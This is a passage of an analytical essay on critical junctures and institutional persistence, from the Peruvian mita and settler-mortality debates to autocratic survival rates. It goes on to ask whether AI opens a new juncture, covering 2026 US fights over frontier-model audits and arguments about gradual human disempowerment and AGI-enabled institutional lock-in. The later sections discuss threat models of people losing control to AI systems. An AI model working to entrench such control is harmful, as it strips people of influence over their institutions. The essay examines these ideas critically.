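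Bernhard gives three causes of chronic instability. External shocks can hit a regime before it is established. The main political actors who agreed to the regime can lose influence to people who never accepted it. Finally, the conditions that create a regime may differ from those it needs to survive. The Weimar Republic illustrates the third cause. Defeat in war and a revolution brought its founding parties to power, but the republic then needed stable majorities in parliament. The three main parties that supported the new constitution won about 76 percent of the vote in January 1919 but only 44 percent in June 1920, and they never regained a majority.

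Capoccia and Kelemen treated the weeks before Hitler took power as a critical juncture with a legacy of twelve years. Bernhard places the Nazi regime in a longer period of instability that began in 1918. This instability differs from that of Argentina after 1955, where the same conflict over Perón's party kept bringing governments down. Researchers who study only junctures that left lasting legacies will overestimate how often a choice made during upheaval becomes entrenched.

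### How incumbents block change

Capoccia accepts that people bend rules and that the losers of old political battles often keep fighting. But he argues that this happens almost everywhere, so it cannot explain why some institutions change and others do not. Theories of gradual change also focus on reformers and neglect the people who resist them. He identifies two features of institutions that can help incumbents resist pressure from below.

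Institutions are harder to change when many laws and policies consistently use the same cultural categories. After the Second World War, West Germany distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatened its "liberal-democratic fundamental order". Its constitution, court rulings, and rules on parties, associations and public employment all used this distinction. Reformers had to argue against a distinction that most people had come to accept. Judges and officials also had reason to keep to the established interpretation, because departing from it could damage their reputations.

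These rules survived considerable controversy. Disputes over the political vetting of civil servants peaked in the 1970s, but the Constitutional Court upheld the practice in 1975. In 2003, the court dismissed a request to ban the far-right National Democratic Party because the government had placed informers among its leaders. It rejected a second request in 2017 because the party was too weak to achieve its aims, but confirmed that those aims were unconstitutional. The authorities did not always apply the rules, yet the distinction behind them survived, which is good evidence that imperfect compliance does not always transform an institution. However, Germany's memory of Nazism may have sustained the distinction as much as the laws did.

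Incumbents can also resist change by controlling the timing of reform. A scandal may force them to put reform on the agenda, but public attention usually fades, and they can delay the decision until it does. Capoccia's examples come from Pepper Culpepper's research on how companies are run. In France during the 2000s, scandals over executive pay repeatedly led politicians to call for tighter regulation. Governments passed the issue to industry committees, and companies avoided substantial compulsory limits. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, the government proposed strengthening minority shareholders' rights. It negotiated with managers for two years and reached a compromise close to their position. By then the public had lost interest, and the managers' lobbying stopped even the compromise from becoming law.

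Capoccia argues that these two features could help observers judge, without waiting decades, whether an institution created in a critical juncture is likely to last. They could check whether its categories already appear in other laws, and whether its leaders control when reform comes up for decision. These checks would give only a probability. He also acknowledges that reformers can overcome deeply entrenched categories, as they did when they won the vote for women and civil rights for ethnic minorities. Both mechanisms make change slower and harder, but neither rules it out.

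### Causes of change

Together, these studies suggest seven causes of change. To last indefinitely, a regime, with or without AI, would have to contain all seven.

- Turnover of rulers and generations: people in office retire or die, and their successors have different ideas and backgrounds.
- Discretion in enforcement: officials can apply the same rule strictly or hardly at all, as different American administrations have done with workplace safety law.
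- Ambiguity in rules: American judges have used the same clause of the constitution, on commerce between states, both to expand Congress's powers and to limit them.
- Organised opponents: people whom an institution disadvantages can unite against it, or use power they hold in other institutions.
- Outside rivals: a competing institution can attract an institution's supporters, and a foreign state can conquer it.
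- Unforeseen shocks: a war or depression can end an institution, and a smaller shock is enough if the institution has been undermining itself.
- Rulers' changes of mind: those who could defend an institution may decide to replace it, as China's leaders did with much of the planned economy.

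## How long legacies have lasted

From 1573 to 1812, Spanish colonial officials forced Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in the mines. This system, the mita, lasted for 239 years. Almost two centuries after it ended, people in the Peruvian districts that had supplied the men were poorer than people in neighbouring districts. Economists call findings like this evidence of persistence, but the word can mean three different things:

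- An institution survives, as the mita did until 1812.
- Its effects survive it. This is true of the mita if the districts would be richer today had the Spanish exempted them.
- A correlation survives, so that a map of the old institution still resembles a map of present incomes, whatever the reason.

A correlation between a past institution and a present outcome is the easiest evidence to find and the weakest, since something else, such as poor soil, could have caused both. Lasting effects also do not show that an institution was hard to remove. The Spanish abolished the mita once the silver had run low, and any harm it did continued afterward. Most evidence on how long rulers and regimes survive comes from separate research in political science.

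### Forced labour in colonial Peru

Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of the mita's boundary. Inside it, over 200 communities had to keep one-seventh of their adult men at work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica, while all communities outside it were exempt. If everything else changes gradually across the boundary, a sudden difference in living standards there is probably an effect of the mita. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

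Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and ethnicity also change suddenly. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru without these sudden changes. She also checked Spanish tax assessments from 1572, the year before the mita began, which recorded what officials thought each district could afford to pay. After adjusting for geography, she found no significant difference in these assessments between the two sides.

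By 2001, household consumption was about 25 percent lower in the mita districts. In 2005, an average of 40 percent of children aged six to nine across the region had stunted growth, and the rate was about 6 percentage points higher inside the mita districts than outside them. The evidence on stunting is stronger because it covers almost 159,000 children in 289 districts, while the consumption survey covers fewer than 1,500 households in 71. With Dell's most flexible controls for location, the estimated effect on consumption was about as large but no longer statistically significant.

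Dell's best evidence for how the effect lasted two centuries concerns land. Large landowners did not want to give up their workers for the mines, so the colonial government discouraged haciendas, estates with their own resident workforce, inside the mita area. Parish reports from 1689 show far fewer haciendas there. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal landholding in these districts without giving peasants enforceable titles. Confiscations, rebellions and banditry followed. Outside the mita area, landowners had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied successfully for roads. The haciendas were gone by the end of the 1970s, but small farmers there still use the roads to reach markets. In the mita districts, more people farm only to feed themselves.

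On this account, the mita's effects have outlasted both the mita and the haciendas that grew up outside its borders. They seem to persist through a constant cause with a colonial origin, rather than a self-reinforcing loop of the kind Stinchcombe described, because a missing road keeps a district poor in much the same way every year. If Dell is right about the roads, a government could reduce the legacy by building some.

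Migration may also explain part of the difference. Dell found little sign that recent migration mattered, but people had good reason to flee the mita while it operated. In 1689, about 53 percent of people in 14 exempt districts had ancestors whom the Spanish had assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35 percent in 15 mita districts. If the healthiest or most skilled people left and passed some of their advantages on to their children, the present gap would partly reflect who moved.

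### Settler deaths and modern incomes

In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) defended a much broader claim they had first made in 2001. They argued that Europeans settled in colonies where they could expect to survive, and built institutions there that protected private property. Where disease killed most newcomers, Europeans set up states designed to extract wealth. The three economists claimed that these differences have persisted and help explain why some former colonies are now much richer than others.

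A simple comparison of institutions and incomes could not show that good institutions raise incomes, because rich countries may be better able to afford good courts. Acemoglu and his co-authors needed an "instrument", something that affected early institutions but had no other influence on present incomes. They chose the death rates European settlers would have faced, which they estimated mainly from records of soldiers. They used these rates to predict how well each of 64 countries protected investors against expropriation in 1985–1995, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then compared the predicted scores with income per person in 1995.

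Doubling the death rate lowered the predicted score by about 0.4 points, and each extra point multiplied income by about 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval about 1.9 to 5.6). Even a multiple of 1.9 would be a very large effect for decisions colonisers made centuries ago.

Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, argued that the death rates were unreliable. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. The other 36 had rates from places that supposedly had similar diseases. The rates for Mali, Niger, Uganda, Angola and three other countries all came from French military campaigns in western Mali, yet they differed widely. Mali's was 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers, because a yellow fever epidemic had killed 49 percent of a force in two months and the calculation multiplied this by six to get an annual rate. Niger's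 was 400 and Uganda's was 280.

Albouy also objected to mixing death rates from soldiers in barracks with those from soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and died of disease much more often. Campaign rates were more common for countries that are now poor, while the rates for the United States and Canada came from barracks. This would make poor countries look unhealthier than they were and so favour the theory. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and adjusted for campaigns and for a few rates based on African labourers, the link between death rates and property protection weakened by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

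Acemoglu and colleagues agreed that some of the rates were too high. They capped every rate at 250 per 1,000, the average a leading nineteenth-century authority gave for European soldiers in West Africa. This made the link stronger, and they reported that it then survived Albouy's other changes. They objected to discarding almost 60 percent of the sample when naval and life insurance records offered other evidence about many of the same places. They also argued that there was no clear line between a colonial campaign and ordinary service, and that Albouy had distinguished the two inconsistently.

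The cap is a sensible way to handle Mali, since a death rate of 400 would have deterred settlers about as much as one of 2,940. But as Albouy pointed out, capping the rates also removes much of the variation within Africa. The result then depends more on differences between Africa and elsewhere, and continents differ in many ways besides their colonial institutions. When Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for both continent and latitude using their original death rates, the confidence interval had no upper limit, although it still excluded zero. Settlers also brought languages, skills and trading connections, any of which could have made their descendants richer. The study is better evidence that something about European settlement had lasting effects than that property rights caused them.

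### When noise looks like history

A more general objection would apply even if every death rate were correct. Neighbouring places tend to be similar in many ways, such as climate, wealth and religion. Two unrelated characteristics can therefore have similar geographic patterns by chance, and ordinary statistical tests greatly overstate the evidence for a link between them.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate this with 250 imaginary towns scattered across a square. They gave each town random values for a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". The two variables were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values for each. A sound test should have found a significant relationship in about 5 percent of trials. Without any correction for location, 38 percent of trials produced a t-statistic (the size of an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty)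 above 2, the usual threshold for significance. In 8 percent of trials it was above 4, which many researchers would consider beyond doubt.

This happens because the towns are not independent pieces of evidence. Counting forty towns in one wealthy region is a little like interviewing one person forty times. In the simulation, the 250 towns gave about as much information about the average as 12 independent towns would have.

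Morgan Kelly had raised the problem in a 2019 paper, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. The version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence* written with Timothy Conley covers 30 studies, including those of Dell and of Acemoglu and colleagues, and uses one of the main regressions from each.

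In their 2024 test, Conley and Kelly first add variables that describe broad geographical patterns, such as a country's north being richer than its south. They then divide the map into a few large regions, usually four, and treat each region as one independent piece of evidence. With only four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level. To check the method, they replace the historical variable with random noise that has the same geographical pattern. In the median study, this noise appeared significant 27 percent of the time under the original methods, and about as often as it should under the new one.

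| | Studies significant at 5 percent, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| As published, by the studies' own tests | 29 |
| With simple geographical trends added | 20 |
| With flexible trends and a few large regions | 2 |

Two studies, one on the Spanish Inquisition and one on the relationship between folklore and trust, pass at the 5 percent level, and two more pass at the 10 percent level. Neither Dell's result for consumption nor the link between settler deaths and property rights is significant. The settler result disappeared after very little adjustment, since adding three geographical variables cut the estimate by more than half. Conley and Kelly also split 27 of the studies into regions, and in 18 of those studies at least one region showed the opposite effect from the study as a whole.

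Defenders of this research can reply that the test is strict and so will miss some real effects. Conley and Kelly accept that their confidence intervals may be wider than necessary, and they emphasise that a statistically insignificant result leaves open whether an effect exists. They also caution that a weakness in one regression does not necessarily extend to the others in the same paper. This matters for Dell, because they tested her consumption result, which she had already found to be imprecise, but not her stunting result.

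Dell's study also rests on more than one correlation. Districts on either side of the mita boundary had similar tax assessments before the mita began, and those inside it had fewer haciendas in 1689. Chance would not explain these patterns, so they make her claim more credible than the consumption test alone would. Most claims of this kind have less evidence about the years in between, and without it, a correlation across several centuries only weakly supports the claim that anything persisted.

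### How long autocracies last

Political scientists who study regimes can usually see when one ended, but they first have to decide what counts as the same regime. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014) identify a regime by the group that controls who can rule and on what terms. By this definition, China's Communist regime survived Mao's death in 1976, but Iran's monarchy ended in 1979 even though another autocracy replaced it. Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About half of the transitions led from one autocracy to another, so a country can remain autocratic for much longer than any of its regimes lasts.

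They distinguish regimes by whether a party, the military or one person controls policy and appointments. Geddes had compared these types in an earlier article, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), and found large differences in how long they lasted. The table gives her approximate averages. The other columns show what each average would imply if a regime's hazard rate, its yearly chance of ending, stayed constant.

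| Type of regime | Average duration | Implied hazard rate | Implied chance of lasting 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military | 9 years | 11 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Personalist | 15 years | 7 percent | 3 percent |
| Single-party | 23 years | 4 percent | 11 percent |

Geddes explained the differences by what each regime's supporters stand to lose. Many officers care more about the unity of the army than about staying in government, and they can return to their barracks. Military regimes therefore often end when the officers disagree and some negotiate a way out. A personalist ruler's supporters usually have no such alternative, so they tend to stay loyal until the ruler dies, the money runs out or someone overthrows the regime by force. In a ruling party, rival factions generally do better by sharing office than by splitting. Their cooperation often ends only after a severe outside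 shock, such as the loss of Soviet support in Eastern Europe in 1989.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), found that the regime outlived the ruler in about nine in ten of the 79 cases where a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. This may be because people close to the ruler have a strong interest in agreeing on a successor quickly. Rulers who die in office have also avoided being overthrown, so their regimes may have been unusually secure to begin with.

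It is hard to tell how much of the difference between types comes from the type itself. A group that is already united may find it easier to build a strong party, so the party may be partly a sign of strength rather than its cause. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way try to address this problem by looking at how regimes began, comparing autocracies that came to power through violent social revolution with all other autocracies since 1900. About 71 percent of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, against about 19 percent of the rest. If a regime's chance of ending had been the same in each of those thirty years, it would have been about 1.1 percent a year for revolutionary regimes and 5.4 percent for the others.

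Levitsky and Way argue that an attempt to transform society provokes resistance at home and often a war with foreign powers. The war may destroy the regime, as happened to Hungary's Soviet republic after 133 days in 1919 and to the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. If the regime survives, it usually comes out of the fighting with a disciplined party, a loyal army and few organised rivals. Levitsky and Way include the regimes that failed early, so the high survival rate does not come from leaving them out.

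These advantages weaken with time. Leaders who fought together die, and their successors have less reason to stick together once the danger has passed. No Soviet leader in 1991 had taken part in the revolution of 1917. The Soviet regime had lasted 74 years, much longer than most autocracies, but its hazard rate had probably not been falling throughout that time. This counts against any simple claim that institutions become safer with age.

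Liberation movements in Southern Africa provide a more recent comparison. *Critical Junctures and Political Development* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines five countries after violent struggles against settler rule. It places the critical juncture just after victory, when the new rulers chose different approaches to reform, and attributes the countries' contrasting regimes, inequalities and national divisions to those choices. It also treats path dependence as gradual adaptation within limits rather than simple inertia.

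That description suits the region's ruling parties. The movements that took power in Angola and Mozambique in 1975, Zimbabwe in 1980 and Namibia in 1990 still governed when the preprint appeared in December 2025. In South Africa, the African National Congress lost its majority in 2024, after thirty years, and has needed coalition partners since. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of the reforms from the effects of other differences between the countries, and it is too early to say how long these regimes will last.

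### Why survivors mislead

People who want to know how long regimes can last tend to think of ones that have lasted, which exaggerates typical durations even when nobody chooses the examples selectively. Suppose that a region always has the same number of regimes, that each has a 5 percent chance of ending every year, and that a new one replaces each that falls. The average regime lasts 20 years, but the regimes that exist on any particular day will last an average of 39 years from beginning to end, because a long-lived regime is more likely to exist on that day.

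Even a complete historical record will include some regimes that lasted unusually long by chance. If 300 regimes all faced a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, we would expect one to last more than 110 years, even though it was no more secure than the others. To show that age made regimes more secure, a researcher has to compare the hazard at different ages across many regimes. If 40 regimes reach their twentieth year and two of them end during it, the hazard at that age is 5 percent. This method also uses regimes that are still standing, which an average of completed durations would leave out.

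The comparison still depends on which regimes are counted. Geddes's 1999 averages, for example, excluded regimes that had lasted less than three years, which makes the typical regime look more durable than it was. None of these data sets include movements that tried to take power and failed. Research on economic legacies may have a similar bias, since a study that finds a surprising link to the distant past is probably easier to publish than one that finds nothing.

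With these problems in mind, the evidence suggests that autocracies typically last one or two decades, while those with strong parties or revolutionary origins often last several. The political legacies of labour incorporation in Latin America lasted between about 20 and 88 years. No regime founded by a social revolution since 1900 has lasted a century, although about a third would if their risk of collapse stayed constant at 1.1 percent a year.

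Some institutions have lasted for centuries. The mita operated for more than two centuries, a small group of merchants controlled Venice for about five, and one dynasty has ruled Oman since the middle of the eighteenth century. These cases show that institutions can last this long, but not how likely they are to do so, because nobody has a complete list of the dynasties and republics that began in similar conditions and disappeared. They also lasted partly by changing. Oman's ruling family governs a very different state in 2026 than it did in 1750.

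## Whether AI has opened a critical juncture

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the Black Death to show how a single shock can send similar societies in different directions. Nagar and Eaves (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, an article on the legal affairs site Lawfare. They expect AI to be a critical juncture like earlier ones, in which existing institutions shape how each country responds.

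### A common shock and different institutions

The plague reached Europe in the 1340s and killed between 30 and 50 percent of the population. Workers became scarce and could demand better terms. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, institutions in western and eastern Europe already differed slightly. Eastern landlords were a little better organised and held larger estates, and eastern towns were smaller and weaker. Lords in both regions tried to hold wages down. England's Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered workers to accept their pre-plague pay, but employers could not enforce it for long, and serfdom declined. Eastern lords had more success, and by about 1600 serfdom there was much stronger than before the plague.

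This explanation relies more on antecedent conditions than on choice. To call the episode a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, a historian would have to show that eastern lords could have acted differently during some fairly short period. That is difficult to show because the divergence took about 250 years.

Nagar and Eaves give four reasons to expect AI to push countries' institutions apart:

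- It affects many sectors, and each in a different way.
- It develops faster than law, so old laws often determine the response. American social media platforms, for example, at first removed deepfakes that people reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as breaches of privacy.
- Access is very unequal. The United States and China hold over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are still offline.
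- Governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister to promote it, while Britain set up an institute to test it for dangers.

They expect the greatest divergence if capabilities grow quickly and stay concentrated in a few countries.

The comparison with the plague has limits. American investors, universities and government contracts helped to create modern AI, whereas medieval institutions did not create the plague. Countries therefore already differ greatly as they encounter AI, and some of those differences helped to produce it. The plague strengthened workers by making labour scarce, but AI may weaken them if it can do their jobs, because labour would then be plentiful.

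Nagar and Eaves show that governments are responding to AI in different ways, but not that these differences will last. A new ministry or testing institute leaves a legacy only if some mechanism sustains it, and they do not identify one. Their evidence fits the more modest claim that AI is a shock which could open critical junctures in particular institutions.

Other writers use the phrase mainly to call for action. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that "we now come to a critical juncture" at which humanity must decide how far to develop AI. He wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. He thinks the outcome is open because people can still decide not to build AGI. But he names no institution, and "humanity" is not a group that can make a decision. He also describes companies and states as caught in a race they feel unable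 to leave. If that is right, the people with the most control over AI had little freedom to choose when he wrote.

### Outside checks on AI developers

A better test is to examine the decisions about one institution. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. At the start of 2025, no American federal law required them to let outsiders check the safety of their models. Over the next two years, politicians and companies considered several ways to change this.

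One proposal would have stopped the states from filling the gap. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Despite the lopsided vote, the states had come close to losing much of their power to regulate AI. Two Republican senators had agreed on a five-year version of the ban two days before the vote, and their deal collapsed only the night before it.

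President Trump then tried to restrict the states without a new law. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he cut off some broadband funding for states whose laws his administration considered "onerous". The states responded differently. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group asked him to veto it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a privacy group complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

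Congress also considered compulsory audits. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, the leading developers would have faced an audit every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

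The companies and the White House chose a voluntary arrangement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would too. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

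In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, because her company sells accredited AI assurance, but an audit means little if nobody checks the auditor's competence or independence.

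Europe shows that binding checks were a realistic alternative. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate the most capable models and fine their developers. The EU has also retreated in part by postponing separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

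### Were the choices really open?

Americans therefore had several options, and a fairly small number of people could choose among them, including the president, the leaders of six companies, a few sponsors in Congress and some state governors. The rejected options are also well documented. In these respects, the situation resembles Turner's account of Germany in January 1933.

It is less clear that the usual constraints had loosened. The best evidence that they had comes from the elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But much of this concern may have been about data centres, and people who object to a data centre's electricity use do not necessarily care who audits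 OpenAI. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

Two constraints remained. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The companies compete with each other and with Chinese developers, so each has a reason to avoid checks that would slow only its own work. In Soifer's terms, some permissive conditions were present, but they had not yet produced a law.

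By early December 2026, the period was at most a candidate for a critical juncture. It had produced neither a lasting change nor a near miss. Nobody yet knew whether the companies would meet their deadlines, and the proposals for compulsory audits were still under consideration. The accord is closest to layering, because it adds voluntary checks and leaves existing law in place.

The most important choice may turn out to be a technical one about how to divide power between the federal government and the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits. In November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let states keep or pass stricter laws.

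If Congress adopted the first version, companies and auditors could spend years building their procedures around the federal rules, and would then have reason to resist stricter ones. Under the second, any state could raise the standard at any time. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A clause that attracts little public attention could have large effects, as Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome did.

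### Losing influence without a turning point

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any such moment of decision. It holds that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions cannot function without people. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Companies need workers, whose wages also pay for what companies sell. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

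AI could weaken this dependence one step at a time. A company that keeps people in jobs AI can do more cheaply may lose business to rivals that do not, and states face similar pressure from other states. If a government came to get most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue and can ignore much of the population. Elections might continue but decide less, which would be a case of drift.

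They also doubt that one institution could make up for the failure of another. A government might share out the profits of AI to protect people who had lost their wages. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so easing the economic problem could make the political one worse.

In Stinchcombe's terms, the state's need for its citizens is a constant cause of their political influence. The argument is strongest if this cause is the main one. But democracies also persist because parties, courts and newspapers have an interest in keeping elections meaningful. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This is some evidence that established institutions can survive a change in the source of the state's revenue, although Norway still needs its citizens' labour.

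Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it. He argues that people who lose jobs or status tend to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–1812 and Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ. The 2026 elections support his view that voters would not remain passive.

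Resistance does not always succeed, however, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will organise while they still have that leverage.

Jedlička adds that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden political break, which he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, gradual technical progress could open a critical juncture well before AI replaced most workers.

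### Dependence and lost skills

People may also find it harder to do without AI because they forget how to do the work themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, use "AI Lock-In" to mean that heavy reliance on AI erodes people's skills and leaves individuals and whole countries vulnerable if the service fails or a foreign power cuts it off. Elsewhere in the AI literature, lock-in usually means a narrowing of long-run outcomes.

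Some early evidence comes from a 2025 study, described in Communications of the ACM, of doctors who routinely used AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate when working without AI fell from 28.4 percent before they began using it to 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so differences between patients or workloads may explain part of the fall.

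Here each step can make it harder to go back, which is path dependence in the narrow sense. A hospital that has used AI for a year could retrain its doctors fairly easily. After thirty years, few doctors might be left who could teach the old skill. But hospitals could prevent this by having staff practise regularly without AI, so the process is not hard to interrupt if somebody notices it early.

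### The evidence on narrowing beliefs

AI may also gradually change what people think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI systems learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again in a stronger form. In the paper, "lock-in" means that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge, even if it is false.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. Each user collects some evidence and also receives the AI's estimate, which the AI forms from the users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ1. Each user gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ2. Users treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they gave the AI, so they count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then updates on their overconfident beliefs and passes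 the overconfidence back to them.

The result depends on (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, feedback from old beliefs grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. As in the squared urn, the outcome then depends on chance events at the start. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

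The model leaves out a good deal, including communication between users and any information the AI could get from other sources. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and independent sources of AI knowledge would counteract the effect.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and an authority who summarised their opinions. On all four political and social topics, the simulated people moved towards one extreme. This shows that the process can happen, but they had been told how much to trust the authority, and real people may behave differently.

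For real-world evidence, the researchers used about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied these were, focusing mainly on morality, politics and religion. They tested whether this diversity fell over time, and then whether its trend turned downwards when a version of the model trained on newer human data replaced an older one.

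| Test, for moral, political and religious concepts | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Trend over time, GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time, GPT-3.5 | Diversity rose |
| Three changes of model version | Trend turned downwards each time |
| The most active 1 percent of users, after version changes | Diversity fell, but the result was not quite significant (p = 0.07) |

The first three results in the table are statistically significant, but the first two point in opposite directions. The evidence on version changes is more consistent, although it weakens for one of the three changes under other measures of diversity. In the analysis of active users, all six measures fell, but only two fell significantly. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and do not know why the drops occurred.

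The study measured what people wrote to a chatbot, not what they believed. People may have used a new version for different tasks, which would change the concepts in their messages without changing their opinions. A year of data also cannot show that a loss of diversity is hard to reverse. The study gives a reason to look for this kind of feedback, but it does not establish that beliefs are becoming entrenched.

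### Why slow accumulation needs a different analysis

Scholars of critical junctures look for a few decisions that mattered much more than others. If influence, skills or diversity of opinion decline slowly, there may be no such decision. Suppose fifty steps each raise the probability of an outcome by one percentage point, taking it from 10 to 60 percent. A single decision with the same total effect would score 0.76 on Capoccia and Kelemen's measure, using the earlier assumption about duration. None of the fifty steps would score more than about 0.015. A historian searching for high scores would find none, although the outcome had become six times as likely.

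The counterfactuals are different too. For Germany in 1933, it makes sense to ask what would have happened if one man had refused to cooperate. If one company had decided not to replace its staff with AI, its competitors might have replaced theirs anyway, so comparing countries or industries with different rules would be more informative. For example, one might require people rather than AI to make certain decisions, while another does not.

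Researchers would also need to follow trends instead of reconstructing a few weeks of negotiation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Researchers would most need to know whether each year's change makes the next one harder to reverse. A steady decline that a government could undo at any time is less worrying than a smaller one that removes the people or organisations who might undo it.

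Slow change can leave more time to act, because the opportunity is not limited to a few months. But it may also reach a point after which people have too little influence to recover what they have lost. Nobody knows where that point would be, and there may be no crisis to mark it.

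## The argument that AI could make institutions last indefinitely

People who lose influence over their institutions have often regained it later. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could prevent this. The paper claims that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

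Some people think the far future is already settled, because humanity will die out, evolution will favour whoever reproduces fastest, or moral reflection will lead everyone to the same values. Others think it will always be open. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the far future is open now, but that people could settle important parts of it fairly soon and in many different ways. Their argument has three parts, all of which assume that AGI exists:

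- People could store detailed goals and values for a very long time without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that pursue those goals faithfully until something outside stops them, or until the goals themselves require them to stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

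### Storing a goal exactly

Writing preserves what people said but not how they would have answered new questions. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about later technology, for example. An AGI could spend years learning what an institution's founders meant, including how they would decide difficult cases, and people could then store the entire AGI. They might also be able to store a detailed computer model of a founder's brain.

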